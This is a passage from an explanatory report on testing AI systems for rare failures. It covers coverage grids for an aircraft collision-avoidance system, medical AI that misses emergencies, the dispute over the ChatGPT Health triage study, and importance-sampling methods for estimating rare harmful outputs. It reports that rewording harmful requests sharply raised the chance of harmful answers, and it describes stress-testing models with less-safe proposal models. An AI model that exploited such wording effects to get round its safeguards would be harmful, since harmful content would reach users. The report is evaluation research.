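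They tried the method on VerticalCAS, a system under development that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Five variables describe an encounter:

| Variable | Range | Bins |
|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | −1,500 to 1,500 feet | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32, reduced to 1 |
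| Time until the aircraft are closest | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 |
| Previous advice to the pilot | 9 possible values | 9, reduced to 1 |

The full grid has 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 combinations. The team excluded the previous advice because it does not describe the positions of the aircraft. They also used a single bin for the other aircraft's vertical speed, because it flew level in all their scenarios. These two changes left 192,000 combinations.

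Physics then removed more. The team counts an encounter as a near collision if the aircraft come within 100 feet of each other vertically. With the other aircraft flying level, the gap can close by at most 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53.3 feet per second. If t is the number of seconds left, the largest altitude difference that could still lead to a near collision is therefore

h = 100 + 53.3 × t

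up to the 1,500-foot limit of the domain. With ten seconds left, for example, the limit is about 633 feet, and the test set does not need an aircraft 1,000 feet away. From about 26 seconds, every altitude difference in the domain matters. The team also removed encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart, such as when the pilot's own aircraft is lower and descending. Together, the two rules cut the grid by 60.2%, to 76,416 combinations.

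The data came from the team's earlier simulations and had 1.97 million rows, but it covered only 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations (3.36%). It covered 2,001 of the 76,416 combinations that mattered for safety (2.62%).

Coverage was low because the rows were concentrated in few combinations, rather than because the dataset was small. Each filled combination held about 305 rows on average, and 69% of the filled combinations were among those the team had removed as unreachable or not critical. If someone had drawn rows at random, with each of the 76,416 combinations equally likely, about 900,000 rows would have been enough, on average, to fill every one. The earlier simulations were not designed for coverage, so the low figures are not a criticism of them. The list of 74,415 missing combinations is useful because engineers can turn them into new scenarios.

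Most of the reduction from 55 million combinations came from the two simplified variables. Fixing the vertical speed is the more worrying of the two, because real aircraft climb and descend. If both aircraft can climb or descend at full speed, the gap can close twice as fast, and every altitude difference in the domain matters from about 13 seconds. The previous advice had at most nine values for each filled combination, so the data could have covered no more than about 0.1% of the full grid. A regulator who sees a coverage figure therefore needs to know which variables the company left out.

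### What a full grid would leave open

A full grid would not show that the system works, because one test case fills a bin whether or not the system gives the right advice. Stefani and colleagues describe coverage as necessary for safety but not sufficient. Even a correct answer proves little about the rest of the bin. If a tester picks one point at random and the system passes, the failure rate across that bin could still be as high as 95%. To bring the upper bound down to 1% in every bin, the tester would need about 300 trials without a failure in each of the 76,416 bins, or about 23 million trials in all.

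Another weakness is that every combination counts equally, so engineers may spend much of their effort on situations that almost never happen. The team suggests that a company could leave out very improbable combinations if the authority agrees. That would save work, but it would again select cases by frequency and could remove the rare, high-stakes ones the grid was meant to include. Smaller bins where errors are more dangerous would be a better use of the same effort. The method allows this, although the study used a constant bin size for each variable.

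The method also needs variables that can at least be ordered. It can convert times of day into levels of light, but it can't handle purely categorical variables. Free text is even harder to handle because its length can be measured, but no agreed set of scales describes its meaning. Changing one word in a message to a health assistant can turn a routine question about a dose into an emergency. Similarly, the MLEAP consortium converted recordings of air traffic control speech into lists of numbers and applied its methods to those, but got no helpful results. Testers of language models therefore measure coverage in other ways, such as by topic or type of attack.

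### ISO 21448 and unknown hazards

Any grid also depends on someone thinking of the right variables. ISO 21448, published in 2022, starts from hazards instead. It deals with harm that occurs because the vehicle's design cannot handle a situation, even though no part has broken. For example, a car with a working camera might misread a row of traffic cones.

The standard divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. For known hazardous scenarios, developers identify what triggers the dangerous behavior, such as low sun or a faded lane marking, and test the system under those conditions. They must also look for unknown hazardous scenarios, for example with long road tests or randomized simulations, until they have evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

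In practice, known and unknown hazards are not clearly separate. A developer can know about a category of hazard without knowing every situation that triggers it, as Waymo did with freeway construction zones.

ISO 21448 leaves the amount of testing to the developer, who chooses a criterion for acceptable risk and works out how much evidence is needed to show that it is met. If the criterion is at most one hazardous event in ten million miles, for instance, the rule of three requires about 30 million miles without such an event. Developers select known scenarios by severity, but they cannot deliberately oversample scenarios nobody has thought of, so estimating the risk from those requires driving that is representative of real use.

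### Rules for frontier models

The rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, list harms that developers must consider but do not specify which inputs a test must contain. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) agree to assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must use state-of-the-art evaluations and include open-ended tests for unexpected behavior. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework. All three use severity to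 select only broad categories of harm. None specifies how many test prompts are enough, although ten prompts about biological weapons would probably fall short of the Code's "state of the art" requirement.

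## What happens when medical AI meets extreme or unusual patients?

Medicine is a good field for studying gaps in coverage because doctors largely agree on which vital signs are dangerous. Researchers can describe a very sick patient of a kind missing from the data and test whether a model detects the danger. *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (Pias, Afrose and colleagues, 2025) does this with models that predict whether intensive care patients will die in the hospital. A later study tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot, on emergencies and started a dispute about how to measure its mistakes.

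### Mortality models and dangerous vital signs

The mortality models learned only from patient records. The main dataset, MIMIC-III, has 21,139 records, each covering 48 hours in intensive care, and the patient died in 13.2% of them. Developers usually test such a model on records held out from the same dataset. But most values in the dataset lie near the middle of their range, so the held-out records contain few dangerously high or low values.

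Pias and colleagues created test patients to fill those gaps. They started from the records of five real patients who survived and had healthy vital signs. In each record, they replaced one vital sign, such as breathing rate, with a new 48-hour series and left everything else the same. They repeated this for values across the whole range in the data. Other tests changed two or six vital signs together, or the patient's level of consciousness. In total, they created 177,507 test patients.

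If a vital sign stayed in the dangerous range, the team labeled the patient as a death, and the model was supposed to raise an alert. In the tests of single vital signs, a predicted risk of death above 22% counted as an alert.

The models missed 66% of the injuries in the synthetic cases, though the detection rate varied a lot between models and tests. The table includes LSTMs, which are neural networks that read measurements in time order, and channel-wise LSTMs, which process each kind of measurement separately before combining them.

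| Model | Detected, one dangerous vital sign | Detected, several at once |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 37.7% | 6.2% |
| LSTM | 37.8% | 45.7% |
| Channel-wise LSTM | 22.4% | 69.3% |

Both neural networks did better when several vital signs were dangerous than when only one was, probably because more of the input indicated danger. So an unusual combination of values is not always harder for a model than a single extreme value.

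### Which conditions raised no alert?

The models raised no alerts for very slow breathing or very low blood sugar. The two LSTMs also failed to detect low blood oxygen and high fever. When body temperature fell below 34 °C, the channel-wise LSTM's estimate of the risk of death rose to 8% at most, well below the level that would trigger an alert. A transformer, a newer type of neural network, responded to more of the dangerous values but still did not detect very slow breathing or high fever.

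Logistic regression failed because it can only raise or only lower the predicted risk as a variable increases. Body temperature is dangerous at both extremes, so the model can be right about only one of them. It assigned higher risk to lower temperatures, which implies that a fever makes a patient safer. Thirteen of the 17 measurements had negative weights, as temperature did. When the team altered a healthy patient's record to make six vital signs dangerously high at once, the model predicted a lower risk of death for every altered version than for the original.

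A developer testing on typical data could easily miss this error. If most temperatures are normal or low, a line that slopes the wrong way for fevers reduces the model's overall accuracy only slightly.

### Are these patients realistic?

Changing only a few variables often produces an unrealistic patient. When blood oxygen falls dangerously low, breathing and pulse usually speed up, but in the single-variable tests both stay normal for two days. The consciousness tests use every combination of scores for eye, speech and movement responses, including a patient who does not open their eyes or move, even in response to pain, yet talks normally and knows where they are. The LSTM rated this patient as more likely to survive than one with a milder injury, which is inconsistent, but such a patient could hardly exist.

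Pias and colleagues also tested models that predict whether someone with breast cancer will live for five years. They varied tumor size almost evenly across the dataset's range, from 0 to 986 millimeters, so about nine in ten of the test tumors were more than ten centimeters across. The main model raised no alert at any size. Some of the predictions counted as failures were probably correct, because the labels required an alert even for tumors under two centimeters, and 87% of all patients in the dataset survived for five years.

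The intensive-care patients' labels have a similar weakness. Two doctors reviewed 18 of them, and the team labeled the other 177,489 using published ranges for healthy vital signs. Those labels may be wrong, because a patient with one bad reading and otherwise perfect health may well survive. The test patients are also far from independent, because nearly all are variations on the same five people.

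The most convincing evidence comes from 12 synthetic patients among the cases that the doctors reviewed. These patients got steadily worse over the 48 hours, and the doctors confirmed that all 12 should have a high predicted risk. The LSTM raised an alert for eight of them, and the other two models in the table for four each, which is 16 alerts in 36 predictions (44%). The team had created these patients by changing healthy records in whatever direction most increased the LSTM's error, so the 44% does not estimate how often the models would catch real patients who are getting worse. But the LSTM still did best, so the way the cases were created doesn't explain why the other two models did so badly.

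The study is good evidence that the models did not learn what dangerous vital signs mean, but only weak evidence about how many real patients they would miss. The harm from a missed alert also depends on what other monitoring the patient has. Intensive-care monitors usually sound an alarm when breathing becomes very slow, whatever the mortality model predicts.

### What do Pias and colleagues propose?

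One suggestion is to check each patient against simple medical rules first, so that obvious emergencies never reach the model. A hospital could also use software that detects when a patient is very different from the training data and refers the case to a doctor. If that software is too sensitive, staff will have too many cases to review. A language model could also serve as the first filter, since its training text probably included the fact that a very low consciousness score is dangerous.

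Pias and colleagues doubt that more training data can fix the problem, because there are too many ways to be critically ill. They tried giving deaths more weight in training and adding artificial examples of patients who died, and neither helped much. But these methods reuse or blend the deaths already in the data, which include few extreme values. The team did not train on newly written extreme cases like the ones in its tests, so the experiment does not rule out that they would help.

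### ChatGPT Health in an emergency

A language model's training text covers far more illnesses than any hospital's records, so it might do better with extreme cases. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) began testing its triage, or how it decides how urgently a patient needs care, two days later. They published the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

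The team wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions: one with only symptoms and medical history, and one that added findings such as laboratory results and vital signs. That made 60 vignettes, or short descriptions of a patient. They ran each vignette under 16 conditions, which combined two options for each of four factors: the patient's race, the patient's gender, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether friends or family had played down the symptoms. This gave 960 responses. Each time, the chatbot had to choose one of four answers:

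- A: monitor the problem at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency room now

Three doctors had already decided which answers were acceptable. Half of the vignettes had a single correct answer, and the other half had two neighboring ones.

Among the vignettes with a single correct answer, ChatGPT Health did best at the middle levels of urgency. It was right in 35% of responses about patients who could stay at home and 48% of responses about emergencies, so its error rates were 65% and 52%. The accuracy figures are easy to misread as error rates because the paper's abstract, which the University of Nebraska Medical Center reproduces, lists them directly after the words "most dangerous failures".

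The chatbot's mistakes were much more serious for patients with emergencies than for those without. According to Healthcare Brew (2026), it never sent a non-emergency patient to the emergency room, and its mistakes with these patients mostly meant an unnecessary doctor's appointment. A patient with an emergency could die from waiting a day or two.

### Two conditions account for the emergency result

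The 52% comes from 33 errors in 64 responses, and those 64 responses cover only two conditions. One was an asthma attack that was leading toward respiratory failure. The other was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acids in the blood that people with diabetes can develop when they have too little insulin. The results for the two were very different:

| Condition | Responses | Not sent to the emergency room |
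|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 32 | 28 (88%) |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 32 | 5 (16%) |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 128 | 0 |

The last row comes from an extra test that Ramaswamy and colleagues ran on January 27, after a reviewer objected that the study had too few emergencies. Anaphylaxis is a severe allergic reaction, and an aortic dissection is a tear in the body's main artery. All four conditions can kill quickly, and the chatbot got every one right, so severity does not explain the chatbot's failures.

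Combining the rows lowers the error rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in actual use, because the team did not choose the six conditions by how often users report them. With so few conditions, the choice of conditions can affect the result more than the number of responses does. One reviewer pointed out that race, gender and the other factors barely changed the answers, so the study effectively ran fewer than 960 separate tests.

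The chatbot's explanations suggest why it missed the asthma attack. They described the patient's slightly high carbon dioxide as an early warning sign, but they also stated that the patient could still speak in full sentences and that the "findings don't prove immediate respiratory failure". Girish Nadkarni, who co-wrote the study, told OPB that the chatbot handled textbook emergencies well but had trouble when there was an "element of time", often misjudging how long a patient could wait (*ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, 2026).

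Adding laboratory results and vital signs did not clearly help with these emergencies. It reduced unnecessary referrals from 95% to 34% among patients who could stay at home, but the error rate for emergencies was 47% without the added data and 56% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. One possible reason is that a list of mostly normal results can make a case look safe even when one result is a warning sign.

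### A warning that appeared at the wrong times

Ramaswamy and colleagues also found a failure in the banner that refers people at risk of suicide to a crisis line. In one vignette, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the patient described only symptoms, but in none of 16 when the patient also gave normal laboratory results. The risk of suicide was the same in both cases.

The team then tested seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, each with and without medical findings, producing 224 responses. The banner never appeared in ten of the 14 vignettes. It appeared in 23 of 32 responses to a patient with no method in mind, but in only one of the six vignettes where the patient had thought of one. Seven scenarios are too few to estimate how often the banner fails, but they show that a test with one message about suicide could have found that the banner always appeared or never did,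 depending on whether the message included blood results.

### Is the training data to blame?

One of the paper's reviewers suggested that the model made errors at both ends of the scale because its training data would contain fewer examples of the most and least urgent cases. The researchers added this to the paper as a possible explanation. They also concluded that if a model is likely to be weak at the extremes, its developers should deliberately test it there.

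The explanation is plausible, but nobody in the exchange measured how often each kind of case appears in ChatGPT's training data. The extra emergencies also count against its simplest form, because if urgent cases in general were too rare in the data, the chatbot should have struggled with strokes as well. The explanation fits better if it is about rare presentations, meaning the way an illness looks at the time. Medical writing probably contains many descriptions of a classic stroke, and fewer of an asthma patient who is still talking normally but will soon be unable to breathe.

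Minor illnesses are common, but people may seldom write about the ones that go away by themselves. The chatbot may also have been cautious by design. A researcher could separate these explanations by training models on different mixtures of cases and comparing their errors, but not by studying a finished product.

### How much does the answer format matter?

OpenAI objected to the study's design. Its spokesperson told Healthcare Brew that the results were "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company argued to Medical Economics that ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, while the study tested a single decision after one message. It added that only a limited number of people had access and that it was still working on safety before a wider release.

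The study's instructions did forbid clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much such instructions matter. The first version of their paper, in March, attributed the triage failures to the test format and not the models. A later version, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, added a second experiment and reached a more cautious conclusion.

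For the first experiment, the team wrote 17 scenarios of its own and tried them on five models. The models chose the right level of urgency 63.6% of the time under exam-style rules and 70.1% of the time when they could reply freely to a message in a patient's own style. The most striking result came from one asthma case, which each model answered 25 times in each format:

| Model | Correct when choosing a letter | Correct in free text |
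|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Three models recommended emergency care when they answered in their own words, but usually chose a less urgent option when the question was multiple-choice. A developer who used only the multiple-choice test would have thought the models could not recognize the emergency.

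The second experiment, which tested six models on the 60 original vignettes, gave different results. Fraile Navarro and colleagues compared the original prompt with three other formats that kept the medical facts the same. When the models replied in free text, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two of the six models tested, converted the advice into one of the four letters.

| Format | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Emergencies rated less urgent than D |
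|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, with a letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style message, free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style message, one letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time, free text made the results slightly worse overall and much worse for emergencies, so the researchers withdrew their general claim that natural conversation restores the models' performance. Overall scores vary by less than six percentage points across formats, but the emergency error rate is three times as high in the worst format as in the best. Someone who checked only the overall score would conclude that the format hardly matters.

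The 50% figure makes many of the free-text errors look more serious than they were. All the free-text errors were rated C, one step below the correct answer. For ketoacidosis, the models typically advised the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones immediately, see a doctor that day, and go to the emergency room if the levels were high or they couldn't check them. The two grading models scored only the main recommendation, not the condition attached to it. In 34 of the 48 free-text responses about emergencies, the advice to go to the emergency room depended on something the patient still had to find out.

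### What is left of each side's case?

The 52% error rate is not a reliable general measure of how often AI systems miss emergencies. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the six models the original prompt, the error rate on the same four emergency vignettes was 17%. The comparison is not exact, because the researchers used only one of the 16 conditions and tested the underlying models, not ChatGPT Health itself. In the original data, ChatGPT Health made one error in four under that condition.

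The asthma result is harder to dismiss because, when the patient described only symptoms, most of the six models' responses in every format underestimated the urgency of the attack. The models chose the emergency room in four of 12 responses to the original prompt, one of six free-text responses to the original wording, and none of 12 free-text responses to the patient-style message. ChatGPT Health had chosen "within 24 to 48 hours" in 15 of 16 responses.

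The doctors disagree about whether it was a failure. The three who wrote the original answers agreed closely with one another and considered the attack an emergency. A doctor on the second team thought same-day care was appropriate for a patient who could still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler. That is one person's opinion, but 28 of the 33 errors in the original study depend on whether the attack was an emergency. A test of rare emergencies can have so few cases that one disputed label determines the result.

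Ramaswamy and colleagues had defended the fixed format during peer review, before the second team's work appeared. They argued that letters are easier to compare than free text and need less interpretation. They also expected real users to get worse results, because users' descriptions would be less complete than a doctor's. Some evidence supports this. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes another study in which a language model gave accurate advice on its own but did much worse when real people supplied the information. Some of them left out details or misunderstood the model's first answer.

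That finding makes it harder to judge conditional advice. "Go to the emergency room if your ketones are high" is good advice for someone who has a test kit and uses it, but it may not be for someone who reads only "see a doctor today". Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend tests in which the model can ask questions and receive answers prepared in advance. Neither team ran such a test, so these experiments do not show whether OpenAI is right that follow-up questions would improve the results.

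The argument mostly doesn't affect the findings about the crisis banner, because the banner is part of ChatGPT's own software and the second team's tests of the underlying models could not check it. The product has also changed since January, so the January results may not describe the current version. In July 2026, CBS News reported in *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* that OpenAI had announced a dedicated space for medical records called Health in ChatGPT.

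### Do medical benchmarks test the worst cases?

OpenAI's HealthBench benchmark tests models on 5,000 realistic health conversations, using grading instructions that doctors wrote. Emergency referrals are one of its themes. When HealthBench came out in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.60, nearly twice the 0.32 of the older GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

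HealthBench also has a worst-case measure, which takes several responses to the same conversation and keeps only the lowest score. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that performance fell by a third on this measure. The measure is a useful check for rare, bad responses to the conversations in HealthBench, but it cannot show how a model handles an emergency that is missing from those 5,000 conversations.

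In *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI reported that doctors had compared responses from GPT-5.5 Instant with those of older models and other doctors, and found that GPT-5.5 Instant was the least likely to miss a warning sign or fail to refer someone for care. The comparison covered 3,500 responses to representative health conversations, so it is good evidence about everyday use. However, if one conversation in a thousand involved an emergency, a random sample of that size would include only three or four.

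The benchmark in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) weights errors by severity. It uses 100 cases based on real questions that doctors sent to specialists at Stanford, plus ten variations of each. Expert doctors rated 4,249 possible actions by how much harm would result from taking a bad one or leaving out a good one. A moderate error counts eight times as much as a mild one, and a severe error counts 24 times as much.

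In the 2026 results, AI systems gave advice that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing could cause severe harm in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order an important test. A benchmark that tested only for dangerous recommendations would have missed most of these errors. The real error rates may be somewhat lower, because the automated grader often counted an action as missing when the response implied it without stating it.

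Wu and colleagues chose the weights of 1, 8 and 24 because small changes to them left the ranking of the systems almost the same. The weights are therefore suitable for comparing systems, but they are not estimates of actual harm. To calculate expected harm, a developer would have to judge separately how much worse a severe error is.

NOHARM also weighs errors by severity. Specialists rated how risky each case was, but the team did not use those ratings to choose cases. Most of the cases are puzzling, non-urgent problems from outpatient care, so a system could rank first for avoiding severe harm with very little testing on emergencies.

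## How can the probability of a rare failure be estimated?

A test made up of emergencies cannot show how often a system fails in use, and a random sample would have to be enormous to show it when failures are rare. Statisticians have long handled this by making failures happen more often than they naturally would, tracking how much more often, and correcting the estimate to match. Researchers have recently adapted these methods to language models.

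### The cost of plain sampling

Suppose a tester runs n independent trials of a system whose true failure rate is p, and estimates p as the share of trials that fail. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing it by p gives the relative error, and for small p this is

relative error ≈ 1/√(np)

A tester who runs n trials of a system that fails with probability p can expect to see np failures. The precision of the estimate depends on how many failures the tester sees. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, or about 100 million trials if the system fails once in a million trials.

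By the rule of three, 3 million trials without a failure would be enough to conclude that the failure rate is below one in a million. Measuring a rate of one in a million to within 10% takes about 33 times as many trials, or about 100 million. A rougher estimate from ten failures takes about 10 million trials. Its relative error is 32%, which is small enough to tell one in a million from one in a hundred thousand.

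Engineers who test driverless cars faced this problem earlier. Even if one simulated drive in a thousand ends badly, estimating that rate with a relative error of 1% takes 10 million drives, according to *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019). On real roads, proving that a car is safe would take billions of miles and endanger the public. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues therefore simulated highway traffic and sampled dangerous situations more often than they normally occur. This let them estimate the probability of an accident in normal traffic 2 to 20 times faster than plain sampling could.

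### Importance sampling

O'Kelly and colleagues used importance sampling, which draws cases from a source where failures are common and gives each case a weight to undo the distortion. For a language model, the source can be a proposal model, which is a version of the tested model that is more prone to fail. Let P(x) be the probability that the tested model gives response x to a certain prompt, and Q(x) the probability that the proposal model does. Let h(x) be 1 if the response is a failure and 0 if it is not. The tester draws k responses from the proposal model and calculates

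estimate = (1/k) × Σᵢ h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

The ratio P(x)/Q(x) is the weight. Here is an invented example with two ways to fail:

| Response | Chance from tested model (P) | Chance from proposal model (Q) | Weight (P/Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 99.99% | 60% | Not needed |
| Failure A | 0.006% | 30% | 0.0002 |
| Failure B | 0.004% | 10% | 0.0004 |

A thousand responses from the proposal model would include about 300 instances of failure A and 100 of failure B. The estimate is (300 × 0.0002 + 100 × 0.0004)/1,000 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000, which is the tested model's true failure rate. The relative error would typically be about 4%. Plain sampling would need more than 5 million responses to be that precise, and a plain sample of 1,000 would probably contain no failures. Real proposal models seldom match the tested model's failures this well, so the reduction in sample size is usually much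 smaller.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions. If the tested model gives a failing response x with probability P(x) and the proposal model gives it with probability Q(x), each appearance of x counts for P(x)/Q(x), so x contributes Q(x) × P(x)/Q(x) = P(x) on average. Adding up P(x) over all failures gives the true rate. This works only if the proposal model has some chance of producing every failure that the tested model can produce. The tester must also be able to calculate both probabilities, which is possible for a language model if its developer gives access to the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word).

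### When a few large weights ruin the estimate

An unbiased estimate can still be wrong nearly every time. Suppose the proposal model in the example produces failure B once in 100,000 responses instead of once in ten. The weight of B then rises from 0.0004 to 4. About 99% of samples of 1,000 responses now contain no instance of B, and their estimates are around 0.00006, which is 40% too low. The other 1% usually contain one instance, which raises the estimate to about 0.004, or 40 times the true rate. The average over many samples is still 0.0001, but a tester who takes one sample will almost certainly get the low estimate and see no sign in the sample that a kind of failure is missing.

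A proposal model can fail very often and still miss some of the ways the tested model fails. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this problem under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. Training the proposal model to fail even more often may worsen under-coverage, because the model may end up producing only the few failures that are easiest to produce.

Long responses add to the difficulty because a response's weight is the product of one ratio per token, and small differences between the two models compound. If the tested model were 5% more likely than the proposal model to choose each token in a 200-token response, the weight would be 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000.

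One safeguard is to draw some of the sample from the original distribution. If that share is 10%, no weight can be larger than 10. This limits how much a single failure can distort the estimate, but the distortion can still be large. In a sample of 1,000, one failure with a weight of 10 would add 0.01 to the estimate, which is 100 times the true rate in the example.

### A test on harmful requests

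Angell and colleagues tested importance sampling on the 313 harmful requests that they had put to five open models. They drew 1,000 responses per request from a proposal model and compared the resulting estimates with those from the 10,000 random responses per request in their earlier experiment. The two estimates agreed for most requests. Overall, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses than plain sampling, and about 500 were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

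The comparison is much stronger for common failures than for rare ones. If a request produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 responses, the random sample contains one such answer on average, so the estimate from that sample has a relative error of about 100%. The researchers also had to leave out requests with no harmful answers in the random sample. The results therefore support the method well for probabilities of one in a thousand or more, but provide little evidence of its accuracy below one in 10,000.

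Harmless requests can also lead to bad answers. Angell and colleagues used 20 leading questions to measure how often two of the models flattered the user, and another 20 to measure how often they made things up. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer of the two behaviors.

For anyone choosing test prompts, the most important result is that rewording a request often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The researchers had another model write 25 new versions of each of 309 requests, keeping the meaning the same and not trying to trick the model being tested. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the probability was about one in 8 million in the original wording and 28% in the riskiest new one. That example is extreme because it compares the original with the worst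 of 25 versions, and the lower figure is too small to check with 10,000 responses. But plain sampling confirmed that the versions with the highest estimates quickly produced harmful answers. A very precise estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to the risk when the same request is worded differently.

The method requires access to the model's internal workings, so outsiders can use it on open models but not on most commercial ones. The experiments also covered only single replies from models that do not reason at length before answering.

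### Can the methods reach rarer failures?

Yang and colleagues tested a newer form of importance sampling on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. They chose events whose true probabilities they could establish separately, to check the estimates against. In the easiest setting to verify, where the event was the appearance of chosen tokens, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for probabilities below one in 10 million. That figure includes the compute used to train the proposal model.

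The estimates were still rough. With 128 responses per estimate from GPT-2 Small, a very small model from 2019, 95% of repeated estimates for these events were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, on average. If the estimate was one in 100 million, the true probability could be from about one in 6 million to one in 1.6 billion. Even an estimate this rough is useful for a failure that a developer has never seen. However, the chosen tokens were not safety failures, and the larger of the two models tested had only about 2.6 billion parameters.

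Another way to find rare responses is to change ordinary ones step by step. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, using a tiny model that writes children's stories. Their program cuts a story at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that favors unusual stories. They then corrected for that preference. They measured how hard the stories were to read and how probable they were under the model, but not whether they were harmful. According to the paper's lay summary, 8 million generated stories were enough to study properties with an estimated frequency of one in a hundred trillion.

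Nobody has checked an estimate that small, because Dorman and colleagues could compare it only with plain sampling. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events with known probabilities, it found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000. This is probably because small changes to one story may never produce a very different kind of story in which the event also occurs.

In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri estimate the failure rate without using weights. They blend the tested model with a less safe variant in different proportions and measure how often each blend gives harmful answers. Among the blends where such answers are common, the logarithm of the rate falls roughly in a straight line as the blend gets closer to the tested model, so they extend the line to estimate the tested model's rate.

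The "30×" in the title refers to sorting prompts by risk, a narrower task than measuring the probability of failure. Pernice and Aranguri took harmful prompts that had produced no harmful answers in 100 responses from one small model, Qwen 3 4B, and tried to predict which would produce at least one in 100,000 responses. Their method needed up to 30 times fewer responses than plain sampling to sort the prompts equally well, and it sorted them better than importance sampling did. Sorting helps decide which prompts to study further, but a method can put them in the right order and still get the probabilities wrong. The straight line is also only an observed pattern, and Pernice and Aranguri warn that it may not hold in other settings.

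### When the input varies

Most of the methods above estimate how often a model fails on a fixed prompt. Developers also want to know how often failures occur across many inputs. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simple version of this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They fed random strings of tokens to very small models and estimated how often a chosen token would be the model's top choice for the next one. They knew the true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000 because they had run about 4.3 billion random inputs of each type.

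Each method had about 65,000 runs, too few for plain sampling to find most of the chosen tokens even once. Importance sampling gave the best estimates. A second approach, which fits a curve to the model's internal numbers and extends it to values that never occurred in the sample, did worse than importance sampling but better than plain sampling.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in the second approach because importance sampling works only if the tester can find failures. They give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular code, so importance sampling would estimate the probability of that code as zero. But it is easy to get an estimate of one in 2²⁵⁶ by treating the code as random.

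In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to more realistic inputs. "Five nines" means a model is right 99.999% of the time. Measuring such a model's failure rate to within 10% by plain sampling would take 10 million runs. The team used math word problems with blanks for the names and numbers, which gave about 100,000 versions of each problem. Three small models answered by majority vote over several attempts.

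The failures were concentrated in a few versions. In one problem about colored balls, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when one fraction was 2/7. Kim and colleagues wrote a program that learns which values cause failures, samples them more often, and weights the results to correct for the oversampling. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer runs than plain sampling. For every other combination of model and problem, the reduction was at most about 17 times, and for some there was none.

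The largest saving, 156-fold, came with 16 votes. For the same model and problem, the saving was about threefold with eight votes and almost nothing with four. More votes cancel out random mistakes and leave the model's consistent ones, which are easier to target. A chatbot that gives each user one answer has no such vote, so its failures may be too scattered for this method to help much. Where failures cluster, the method also lists the values that cause them, which developers can add to a test set.

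### Reaching a rare failure in steps

Subset simulation, which Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced in 2001, divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. It needs a score for how close each input came to causing a failure. The tester runs, say, 1,000 random inputs and sets a threshold that only the top 10% reach. The tester then makes small random changes to those 100 inputs, rejecting any change that takes an input back below the threshold, until there are 1,000 inputs above it. The tester sets a second threshold that only the top 10% of these reach, and repeats the process until the threshold reaches the level that counts as a failure.

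The probability of failure is the product of the shares at each level:

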